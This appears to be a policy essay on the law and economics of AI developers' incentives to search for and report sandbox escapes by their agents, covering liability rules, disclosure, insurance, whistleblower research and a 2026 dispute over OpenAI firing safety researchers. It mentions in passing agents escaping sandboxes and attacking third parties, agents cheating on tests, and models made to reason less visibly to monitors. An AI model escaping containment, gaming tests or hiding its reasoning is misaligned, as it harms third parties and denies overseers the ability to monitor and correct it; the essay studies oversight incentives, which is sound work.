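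A duty to report can also lead a company to cancel monitoring it already does. Suppose the monitoring is worth 3 to the engineering team because it helps them debug training runs, and staff pass on 40% of the gaps it reveals. The company keeps the monitoring because its expected cost is 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2. If a duty to report raises the share to 80%, the expected cost becomes 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. The company then cancels the monitoring, and leaders go from hearing about 40% of gaps to hearing about none. But if the monitoring were worth 5 to the engineers, the company would keep it, and the duty would double the number of gaps that get fixed. The duty's effect therefore depends heavily on how much a developer wants the monitoring for its own reasons.

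Most real warnings are also less certain than the engineer's. Suppose an odd log entry raises the chance of a gap to 0.5. Following it up costs an expected 1 + 0.5 × 30 = 16. If the law requires actual knowledge and an ambiguous warning doesn't count, ignoring it costs nothing, so the leaders will ignore it. If constructive knowledge is enough and the warning does count, ignoring it costs 25, so they will investigate.

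### Negligence and the decision to learn

Much of accident law instead uses negligence, under which a company is liable for harm if it was careless. A court then has to decide whether failing to find out about a risk counts as careless.

If the court asks whether the company should have searched, it compares the search cost of 3 with the expected loss of 5 and finds the company negligent for not searching. Expecting this, the company searches. If the court asks only whether the company acted sensibly given what it knew, a company that never searched owes nothing and has no reason to search. Without searching, it knew only that the gap had a one-in-ten chance of existing, and closing it would have cost 20 to prevent an expected loss of 5, so doing nothing was sensible.

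Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, gives a general model in which people who might cause harm first choose whether to learn how serious it could be, and then how careful to be. Strict liability leads them to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, because they bear the whole cost of accidents. Negligence also works well if the court requires people to have learned what was worth learning, but other versions of the rule can lead to too little investigation or too much.

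Negligence can lead a company to investigate too much, because a company that takes reasonable care isn't liable for the harm that remains. Suppose repairing the sandbox reduced the expected loss to 10 instead of eliminating it. Knowing about the gap would save society 50 − 20 − 10 = 20. For a company that could otherwise be found negligent, the saving would be 50 − 20 = 30, because outsiders bear the remaining 10 after a reasonable repair. Such a company would sometimes pay for a search that cost more than it saved society.

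Shavell's favorable result for strict liability is consistent with the third row of the table. That row adds a cost of reporting that the company bears and society mostly doesn't, so the company's calculation differs from society's.

### Compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies how disclosure rules affect testing. In its model, each company makes a different product and doesn't know how much harm the product will cause, but can pay to find out. Buyers know the general distribution of risks, but they can't observe the risk of a particular product or whether its maker has tested it. The analysis starts with the case where companies are not liable for harm.

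If disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests its product publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers suspect companies that publish nothing, but they can't tell which of them found a danger and which never tested. Mandatory disclosure makes testing less attractive because a company that finds a danger has to reveal it.

A second illustrative calculation shows how large this effect can be. In it, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its maker earns 100 if buyers know it is safe, 4 if they know it is dangerous, and 36 if nobody knows.

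- Under mandatory disclosure, testing brings an average of 52, compared with 36 for not testing. The test is worth 16.
- Under voluntary disclosure, suppose half the companies test. Buyers treat silence as a bad sign, so a silent company earns about 22. Testing brings an average of 61, because a company that gets bad news still earns 22 by saying nothing. The test is worth 39.

These profits follow from a straight-line demand curve, one of the cases in the paper. A test that costs 25 would go ahead under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure.

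Companies have more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Under a voluntary rule, a company that tests can withhold a bad result, and a company that never tested is worse off because buyers may suspect it of hiding one. Under a mandatory rule, buyers believe a company that says it has nothing to disclose, so it loses less by not testing.

A company still benefits from testing under mandatory disclosure, because knowing the risk helps it set a better price. The model therefore predicts that companies will test less, but stop altogether only where testing is expensive. Companies probably test too little to begin with, because buyers receive part of the benefit. If demand is linear and disclosure is mandatory, a test is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society.

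Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple condition for telling which. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers all the information that companies have, while voluntary disclosure gives companies a reason to gather more but lets them suppress the worst of it.

They did find that the problem would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because it could then require both testing and disclosure. Real testing rules are narrower. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire but not for the toxicity of the smoke. A law on sandbox testing would presumably have similar gaps, since regulators know less than developers about how agents escape.

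A negligence rule doesn't change the model's results. Companies take reasonable care in making the product, so they never have to pay for harm, and buyers still worry about the remaining risk. The model covers only negligence in manufacturing, not in failing to test or warn. Under strict liability, the disclosure rules all have the same effect. Buyers know they will be compensated for any harm, so they don't care about the risk, and a company loses no sales by disclosing it.

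This last result offers limited reassurance about frontier AI because it depends on disclosure having no drawback in the model except frightening buyers. A developer that reports a sandbox gap may also face a delayed release and an investigation, which is why the cost of reporting mattered under strict liability in the first example.

Much of the harm from AI agents also falls on people who aren't using them. OpenAI's escaped agents harmed Hugging Face, for example, which was not using them. If customers care only about their own safety and there is no liability, a developer gains nothing from proving that its agents don't attack third parties, so it has little reason to test for this under either disclosure rule. In practice, customers might worry that an agent that breaks into other people's systems would misbehave on theirs too.

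### Liability that punishes self-policing

The strict-liability row assumes that the victim always finds out who caused the harm. If victims trace only half of all attacks to the right developer, not searching costs the company 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it costs to search, so it doesn't search. In this example, the company searches only if it expects victims to trace at least 80% of attacks.

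A company's monitoring can also make the company easier to catch, which is why monitoring raised expected fines by half in Arlen and Kraakman's example. A regulator can offset this by reducing fines for companies that police themselves. In that example, the fine for a company that monitors has to fall by more than a third before monitoring lowers its expected fines, and by somewhat more to cover the cost of monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman favor a liability system that includes such a reduction.

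In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) applied similar reasoning to companies that check their own compliance with environmental law. A regulator wants such a company both to look for violations and to correct them, but a fine that encourages one may discourage the other.

Under knowledge-based liability, no level of liability for known gaps gets the company in the sandbox example to search. A legislature might try to encourage searching by reducing what a company owes for harm from a gap it knew about. But if the liability for a loss of 100 falls below 60, the company leaves known gaps open, because it expects ignoring one to cost less than the 30 it would spend on closing and reporting it. It still doesn't search, because it owes nothing for harm from gaps it doesn't know about.

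Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the company investigated. Since regulators often can't observe that effort, the paper suggests three substitutes: how the regulator discovered the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it. All three leave evidence, but a company could disclose a few small violations to look diligent while not investigating problems that would be expensive to fix.

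### A discount for confessing

Companies that report themselves often receive lighter penalties. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) calculates how much lighter those penalties should be. In the model, people decide whether to do something harmful. The authorities examine each person with probability p and impose a sanction s on anyone they catch, so an offender's expected sanction is p × s. If the penalty for confessing is also p × s, offenders lose nothing by confessing.

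With a one-in-five chance of an examination and a sanction of 100, the penalty for offenders who confess is 20. The expected penalty for the offense is the same as before, so deterrence doesn't change. But the authorities save money because they don't have to examine people who confess. If 300 out of 1,000 people offend, examining one in five takes 200 examinations without confessions and 140 if all 300 confess. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a certain 20 instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying 100.

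This is a good argument for rewarding reports, but the people in the model know what they have done, whereas a developer may not know whether its agents broke into a computer system last month.

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that they did, a search of old logs would cost 1, and the company would face the penalty even if it hadn't known. Not searching costs an expected 0.1 × 20 = 2, while searching and confessing costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. A confession penalty of 20, which makes the company indifferent between confessing and staying silent, therefore gives it no reason to pay for a search. To get it to search, the confession penalty would have to fall below 10, because only one search in ten finds something and the discount has to cover the cost of all ten.

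This leniency also weakens the incentive to prevent break-ins, because a company that can settle one for less than 10 has less to lose than a company that expects to pay 20. An authority could compensate by examining more companies or raising the penalty for failing to report, but both have limits.

### Insurance

Newer models add liability insurance, which can change Shavell's results considerably. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models an activity that might cause large or small damages. The person responsible can find out which before deciding how careful to be. An insured person may refuse this information, even though it is free and always helps in choosing the right precautions.

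Insurance can discourage a company from searching for problems, because searching is a gamble. In the sandbox example under strict liability, an insurer that breaks even would charge an unsearched company a premium of 5. If the company searches, it has a 0.9 chance of paying only 1 and a 0.1 chance of paying 31. The average is 4, but a risk-averse company may prefer the certain 5. Without insurance, a company that didn't search would risk a loss of 100, which is much worse, so even a risk-averse company would search.

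According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's review of earlier research, Crocker and Doherty had similarly concluded in 2000 that, under negligence, people may choose to stay uninformed and insure against the unknown cost of meeting the legal standard. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's own earlier models, information could have a negative value if insurers could tell who had investigated, but if they couldn't, the policies they offered made it worthwhile to investigate.

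This probably doesn't matter much for a large frontier developer. A company with billions of dollars in revenue has little reason to fear a cost of 31 million, so it can base its decision on the average cost. The model also assumes that the person responsible can afford the worst damages, and it doesn't apply to nonfinancial sanctions, such as an order to stop training. But an individual manager may be far more nervous than the company, because he doesn't have a hundred other projects to offset the loss if a search turns up a gap that delays the release he was hired to deliver.

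Insurers also raise premiums at renewal after a bad claim, which restores some of the incentive to investigate. They could require a search as a condition of coverage, but they would need to know enough about sandboxes to tell a real search from a superficial one.

### What competitors learn

Even a company that pays for all the harm it causes may search too little, because its discoveries also benefit others. Suppose three developers use the same sandbox design, and the search costs 6 instead of 1. Under strict liability, each company expects to lose 5 if it doesn't search, which is less than the cost of the search alone, so none of them searches. But one search could protect all three. The search and expected repairs of 2 at each company would cost 12 in total and avoid an expected loss of 15.

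A duty to report lowers the value of a search to the company that pays for it, but raises its value to everyone else, provided the report reaches other developers and not only a regulator. For example, when OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory, any other company running the same software stood to benefit. Developers could also share the cost of the search.

### Damages too large to pay

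Strict liability has its intended effect only if the company can pay. If the sandbox developer had 60 in assets, an attack that caused a loss of 100 would bankrupt it but cost it only 60. Its expected cost of not searching would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3, which is less than the search cost of 4, so it wouldn't search. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, discussed in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

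The largest developers could pay for most accidents that have happened so far, but probably not for the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage would pay at most a tenth of it, so strict liability would lead it to spend much too little on looking for hazards of that size.

Nuclear power has the same difficulty. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that this cap does not limit the harm itself, but still suggests a similar cap for AI developers that obtain a federal safety certificate, because it would reward them for adopting strict standards.

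A liability cap of 60 for everyone would stop the sandbox company from searching, just as having only 60 in assets does. Limiting the cap to companies that search would preserve the incentive to search, because the others would still face the full 100. Much would then depend on how well the certifying body could judge the quality of the search.

### Reasons to look anyway

The 0 in the knowledge-based row is probably too low for most developers. After an attack on strangers, a company loses customers, staff and time even if no court holds it liable. If its total losses would exceed 80, its expected loss from not searching exceeds 0.05 × 80 = 4, so it searches out of self-interest. OpenAI halted work on a research model after the Hugging Face attack and then faced subpoenas and a lawsuit. Losses on this scale are easy to imagine after an attack like that, but harder to imagine when an agent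 only fetched one web page.

Developers also need to understand their models. An agent that cheats on its tests gives researchers misleading results, and one that learns to escape during training may still try to escape after release. Monitoring that catches such behavior is useful regardless of the law. In the example, engineering benefits above 4 would make the company search under every rule in the table.

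These motives give a company strong reasons to look for faults that would spoil its product, but weaker reasons to look for faults that would hurt only outsiders. Concern for its reputation can also discourage a company from looking, because embarrassment is one of the drawbacks of reporting a gap.

A duty to report makes less difference when problems might leak anyway. Without leaks, looking for a gap and fixing it quietly has an expected cost of 3, compared with 4 under a duty to report. If there is an even chance that the news would get out and cost the company 10, the expected cost of the quiet approach rises to 3.5. If a leaked cover-up would cost 20, it rises to 4, and a duty to report adds nothing to the expected cost of searching. Where employees talk to journalists, leaders may therefore have less to lose from a reporting rule than they think.

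A decision not to investigate can also leak, as the OpenAI executives' replies to the emails about monitoring did. If one in five such decisions becomes public, and each one that does costs the company more than 20, the risk of a leak has the same effect as the fine in the table.

### Whether good records lower liability

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, countering the worry that a company's own records will be used against it.

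Kierans and colleagues base their argument on negligence law. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court can therefore find that a whole industry has been careless. Kierans and colleagues think that courts could use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. The framework's suggested actions include a plan to halt the development of a system that poses unacceptable risk. A company would have a good defense if its records showed that it had such a plan and used it, and would be exposed to liability otherwise.

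Kierans and colleagues support this with examples from other industries. Researchers who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear power reported that well-documented governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and financing easier to get. Kierans and colleagues credit the strict documentation standards for aviation software with reducing uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation. They also cite a study of Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster, which described a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

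The evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Judges' and insurers' accounts to researchers are useful, but they don't compare what well-documented and poorly documented companies actually paid. The Fukushima study shows that avoiding knowledge can be disastrous, but not whether records save a company money. None of the examples comes from a lawsuit against an AI developer.

The argument also depends on the liability rule. A record of careful searching helps as a defense only if the law would otherwise hold an ignorant company responsible. It may help a lot under negligence, if the court asks whether the company should have searched. If a company is liable only for problems it knew about, one that never looked needs no defense. Under strict liability, the record is no defense against paying compensation, though it may help against extra penalties.

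The company's response to the search matters even more. In the example, nine searches in ten find no gap, and each leaves the company with a helpful record. If the tenth finds a gap and the company closes it, the record still helps. If the company launches without closing the gap, the record may be the victim's best evidence. Leaders therefore have much less to fear from recording bad news if they expect to act on it.

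## Whether a duty makes employees speak up

A duty to report helps only if it changes what employees do. In the earlier hypothetical calculations, it raised the share of problems that staff passed on from 40% to 80%. No published study seems to have measured the real effect at an AI company. The evidence comes from other workplaces, laboratory experiments and, since October 2026, a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI.

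### Duties, money and protection

The most direct comparison comes from survey experiments in *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010). A representative panel of more than 2,000 employees considered whether to report illegal conduct under different legal rules. The rules offered a reward, protected people who reported, imposed a duty to report, or made people liable for keeping quiet.

They concluded that a duty can be enough when the misconduct already offends people. A reward is then unnecessary and may backfire. Offering money sometimes reduced reporting, probably because people who would have reported out of conscience didn't want to be paid for it (economists call this crowding out). When people cared less about the misconduct, they needed a stronger outside incentive.

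This is a problem for frontier developers, because hardly anyone is offended when a model fetches a web page. If the result carries over, a duty alone would work well on an engineer who finds that a colleague faked a safety test, but badly on one who finds an odd line in a log. However, reporting a model is also easier than reporting a person, because it accuses nobody except perhaps whoever set up the sandbox, so the engineer may need less encouragement. The experiments dealt with illegal conduct and can't show which of these effects is larger.

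Another weakness of the design is that people risk nothing by saying they would report their employer. Feldman and Lobel found a "holier-than-thou effect", in which people credit themselves with better motives than they credit others. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment with real money at stake and got a different result on rewards. Money increased reporting and did little to crowd out other motives. They also found that the prospect of being judged by others made people less likely to report when the public knew little about the harm. An engineer who reports an obscure flaw in a test environment is in roughly that position.

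Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light. In healthcare, where the government often shares the money it recovers with whistleblowers, the figure was 41%, compared with 14% elsewhere. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost the job, left under pressure or ended up with very different responsibilities. The study covers only frauds that came out, so it can't show how many employees kept quiet, and healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Still, a duty with a mild penalty for staying silent will do little to persuade an employee who knows what often happens to whistleblowers.

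Protection against retaliation is the obvious remedy, but it has a cost of its own. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, had laboratory participants play employers, employees and prosecutors. An employer could break the law and could dismiss an unproductive employee, an employee could accuse the employer truthfully or falsely, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. They compared two kinds of protection:

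- Belief-based protection is easy to get, because it requires only a claim to have believed that something was wrong.
- Fact-based protection is stricter and requires facts that support the report.

Employees made more reports, both true and false, when protection was easy to get, since an unproductive employee could save her job by accusing her boss. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate any given report, which weakened deterrence. Making protection harder to get reduced both problems.

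SB 53 requires good faith to use the anonymous channel and reasonable cause, a harder test, to sue over retaliation. The harder test looks sensible on the laboratory evidence, but that evidence comes from an experiment in which a prosecutor can find out whether the employer broke the law. Two competent researchers can look at the same strange model behavior and disagree for months about whether it was dangerous. A rule that protects people only when they turn out to be right would discourage reports of such behavior. False accusations also seem a smaller worry when they are made against an AI agent, although an employee who expects to be fired could still report a safety concern to gain protection.

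### Too many reports

Under a duty to report, people are punished for staying silent but usually not for making a pointless report, so cautious people will report too much. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, worked out the consequences for banks, which must report possible money laundering to the government.

In his model, a bank sees how suspicious each transaction looks and decides which ones to report. The government can't investigate everything, so it relies on the bank's judgment. The bank pays a fine if a transaction it didn't report turns out to be laundering. A small fine gives it too little reason to monitor and report. As the fine grows, the bank reports less suspicious transactions too, and if the fine is large enough, it reports all of them. The government then knows no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

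The American figures fit this account. Banks filed roughly 60,000 reports of suspicious activity in 1996 and more than 500,000 in 2006. Takáts points out that prosecutions for money laundering fell even as fines and reports rose. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, later surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed some 640,000 reports, and at the median bank only 4% of reports led law enforcement to follow up. The group had a reason to publish that number, since banks would like fewer obligations, and a report that leads to no follow-up can still be useful years later when an investigator searches the database. Neither set of figures proves that the fines caused the increase in reports, because banks also got better software over those years.

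The same thing could happen at a frontier developer. In an invented example, staff notice 1,000 odd events a month, of which 10 are real escapes, and the safety team has time to investigate 60.

| | Staff report | Real escapes among them | Team investigates | Real escapes it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 60 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Duty, with discipline for silence | 600 | 9 | 60, chosen at random | 0.9 |
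| Duty, with a larger team | 600 | 9 | 400 | 6 |

With the duty in place, the team receives reports of three more real escapes but finds five fewer. It would need more than six times its old capacity to find as many as it did before.

The random choice is the harshest assumption here, because a developer has better ways to sort reports. Its staff could estimate how likely each problem is, and an AI model could read the logs first and rank the reports. This probably makes over-reporting less serious for a developer than for a bank regulator, if the model ranks well. Takáts suggests lower fines and a small fee for each report, so that the bank thinks before filing. An employer shouldn't charge its engineers, but asking them for two sentences on why the event matters would have much the same effect.

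Who has the duty also matters. In about eighteen US states, every adult who suspects child abuse must report it, while other states require this only of certain professions, such as teachers and doctors. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared the two groups of states using national data from 2013. Reports of physical abuse were less likely to be confirmed in the states that required everyone to report.

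This is a comparison at one point in time between states that differ in many ways, and an unconfirmed report isn't necessarily wrong. But the yield might fall because a teacher has training and sees many children, while a neighbor may have heard one argument through a wall. A developer that required its recruiters and accountants to report strange model behavior would probably get reports like the neighbor's. Reports from the people who run tests and read logs would be more like the teacher's.

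### Confiding in people who must report

People may also tell an employee less if the employee has to report what they say. This has happened at American universities, many of which require staff to pass on anything a student tells them about a sexual assault, whether or not the student agrees. A student who wants advice but not an investigation may then tell nobody. *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (Holland, Cortina and Freyd, 2018) examined the policies of 150 campuses and found that 88% imposed this duty on most or all employees. It also reviewed the available research and found little support for the assumption that such rules help survivors.

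The article is a review and not an experiment, so it can't say how many students stayed silent because of the rules. The stakes for a survivor of assault are also far more personal than for someone who has seen a suspicious log entry. The closest parallel at a developer is an engineer who thinks the escape was her own fault. Suppose she left a network port open. Today she might ask a friend on the security team to help her work out what got through. If her friend has to report whatever he hears, she may close the port and say nothing, and then nobody checks what the agent did while it was open. (Aviation authorities deal with this by giving some immunity to people who report their own mistakes.)

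A duty on managers has a similar risk, because a manager may have to report anything an employee mentions informally. In its policy, OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly, which is sensible but might make a nervous employee hesitate to mention a worry they aren't sure about. Giving staff someone to consult without starting a formal process would help, as long as that person still escalates real emergencies.

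### What AI staff say about speaking up

Surveys of AI workers suggest that many keep quiet, but the surveys are poor. The most striking figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, which published the results on its own blog. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

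The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it would count someone who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim. It was also put to AI workers in general, and people at a small software company may differ greatly from frontier developers' staff. The 82% is therefore a bad guide to how often dangerous problems go unmentioned at OpenAI or Anthropic. The reasons for staying silent may be more applicable, since frontier staff often have far more equity to lose.

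AIWI has interviewed insiders at frontier AI developers. *Call on AI companies* reports from these interviews that many current and former employees don't know, understand or trust the internal reporting channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are presumably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews show that these fears exist but not how common they are.

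The second insider's prediction matters for the design of a duty because a law against retaliation works best when a court can see the retaliation, as with a firing. It does much less when a manager stops inviting an employee to interesting meetings.

A better survey is coming, an anonymous questionnaire that AIWI developed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how the company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. The design shows how hard this group is to study. Every question is optional, respondents needn't name their employer, and the software doesn't record IP addresses. To check that respondents really work at a lab, AIWI relies partly on trivia that only an insider would know. It won't rank companies. Self-selection will still be a problem,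 because employees who are frightened enough may not open the survey.

AIWI has also collected the stories of 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous insiders from AI and big technology companies. One person's reports to regulators contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles. But because these stories all come from people who spoke up, they can't show what share of employees do, or what would have persuaded the rest to.

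The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research that found that engineers see ethical risks in their work but that workplace culture keeps them from acting. The finding is preliminary, and the researchers plan to test it with a larger survey. If it holds, a duty aimed at making people notice or care about risks would not address what keeps them from acting.

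Lawsuits describe individual cases in more detail, but only from one side. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), a former xAI engineer named Kim says in a 2026 lawsuit that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his insistence on safety mechanisms. He says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. By his own account, he didn't need a duty to make him speak up. If his claims are true, the company stopped his warning before it reached its leaders.

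### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026. The three safety researchers had been arguing inside the company that future models should remain monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning and see what it is planning. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing any confidential information with outsiders.

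Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account. Over the summer, workers at several AI companies discussed plans for models that would reason longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist. He then helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt.

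Korbak also knew Greenblatt through work. Korbak was on the team that dealt with METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two communicated on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source, according to Balesni, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

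OpenAI's research leaders defended the decision in a statement on October 9, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

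Each researcher says OpenAI gave a different reason, and none of them received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled.

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was about how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. According to the researchers' open letter, quoted by Financial Express, he had checked in with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
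- Wang says OpenAI told her it was for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she says, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Any company would investigate after losing one of its most valuable secrets, and self-deleting messages destroy evidence that could clear people or implicate them. Korbak replies that using such messages is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI may well have evidence that it can't publish, but so far it has asked people to take its word. Balesni allowed for a less sinister explanation than retaliation, writing that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with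 paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The firings could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Its remaining staff know that three colleagues who talked to outside evaluators lost their jobs, but not what those colleagues did wrong. A careful employee will respond by talking to evaluators less. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he has a grievance, but such fear would not be surprising.

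OpenAI had earlier fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

A duty to report would not have changed what Korbak, Balesni and Wang did, because they had already taken their concerns to colleagues, executives and the board. It would affect people who are less sure of themselves, who are also the most likely to have been deterred by the firings.

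### Reactions to the dismissals

The timing looked bad for OpenAI because its president had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two days earlier, which commits companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) complained that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch works for AIWI and is not a neutral observer. The sharing is also only alleged, and an agreement to show evaluators certain things doesn't entitle every employee to show them everything.

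On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked him to explain by November 13 what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

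In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on November 16, California alleges, among many other claims, that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. No court has ruled on this allegation, and OpenAI's statement to NPR addressed the suit in general.

On the same day, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work they assess, which OpenAI said would help them find failures it hadn't anticipated. The agreements address the fear that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to exclude outsiders.

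But the agreements limit how assessors can use what staff tell them. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

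This rule has a fair reason behind it, since an employee can be wrong or repeat gossip. It may also protect staff, because a finding that Apollo has established independently doesn't point to any employee. But it means that an employee who risks telling an assessor something can't count on anyone outside OpenAI hearing it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

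### Punished for speaking, punished for silence

The dispute shows what could go wrong if a developer with strict confidentiality rules added a duty to report. Suppose the engineer with the stray web page works under both. Her company will discipline her for hiding an escape, but also for giving sensitive information to anyone who isn't cleared to have it.

Suppose an employee has a log that proves an escape but also contains details of how the new model works. Her manager is cleared to read it, but the incident response team may not be. An assessor from a nonprofit, who works nearby, has asked staff to mention anything odd. Whatever she does, her employer will be able to cite a rule against her later. If she sends the whole log, she may break the confidentiality rules. If she removes everything sensitive, her report may be too vague for anyone to act on, and after a disaster somebody will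 ask why she left out the important part. If she waits for permission, she may miss the reporting deadline.

To illustrate the employee's incentives with invented numbers, suppose she considers only her own interests and the expected trouble to her from reporting totals 4.

| Rules at her company | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Once she has read the log, she | Cost of having read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
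| No duty | 4 | 0 | stays silent | 0 |
| Duty to report | 4 | 5 | reports | 4 |
| Duty, strict confidentiality | 6 | 5 | stays silent | 5 |
| Duty, clear permission to share | 1 | 5 | reports | 1 |

The duty works as intended in the second row. Adding strict confidentiality rules stops it from working and leaves the engineer worse off than before. The last column matters most for investigation. She loses nothing by reading the log when there is no duty, because she can keep quiet about it, but under a duty she would have been better off not opening it. An engineer can therefore have the same motive to stay ignorant as her company's leaders, and that motive is small only in the last row. Many real engineers will open the log anyway, out of conscience and curiosity.

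The law only partly helps an employee who wants to tell a nonprofit assessor about an agent's escape. SB 53 stops developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects. Federal law also gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A nonprofit assessor is neither, and an agent's escape may not violate any law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that companies can neutralize whistleblower statutes through the agreements they require staff to sign.

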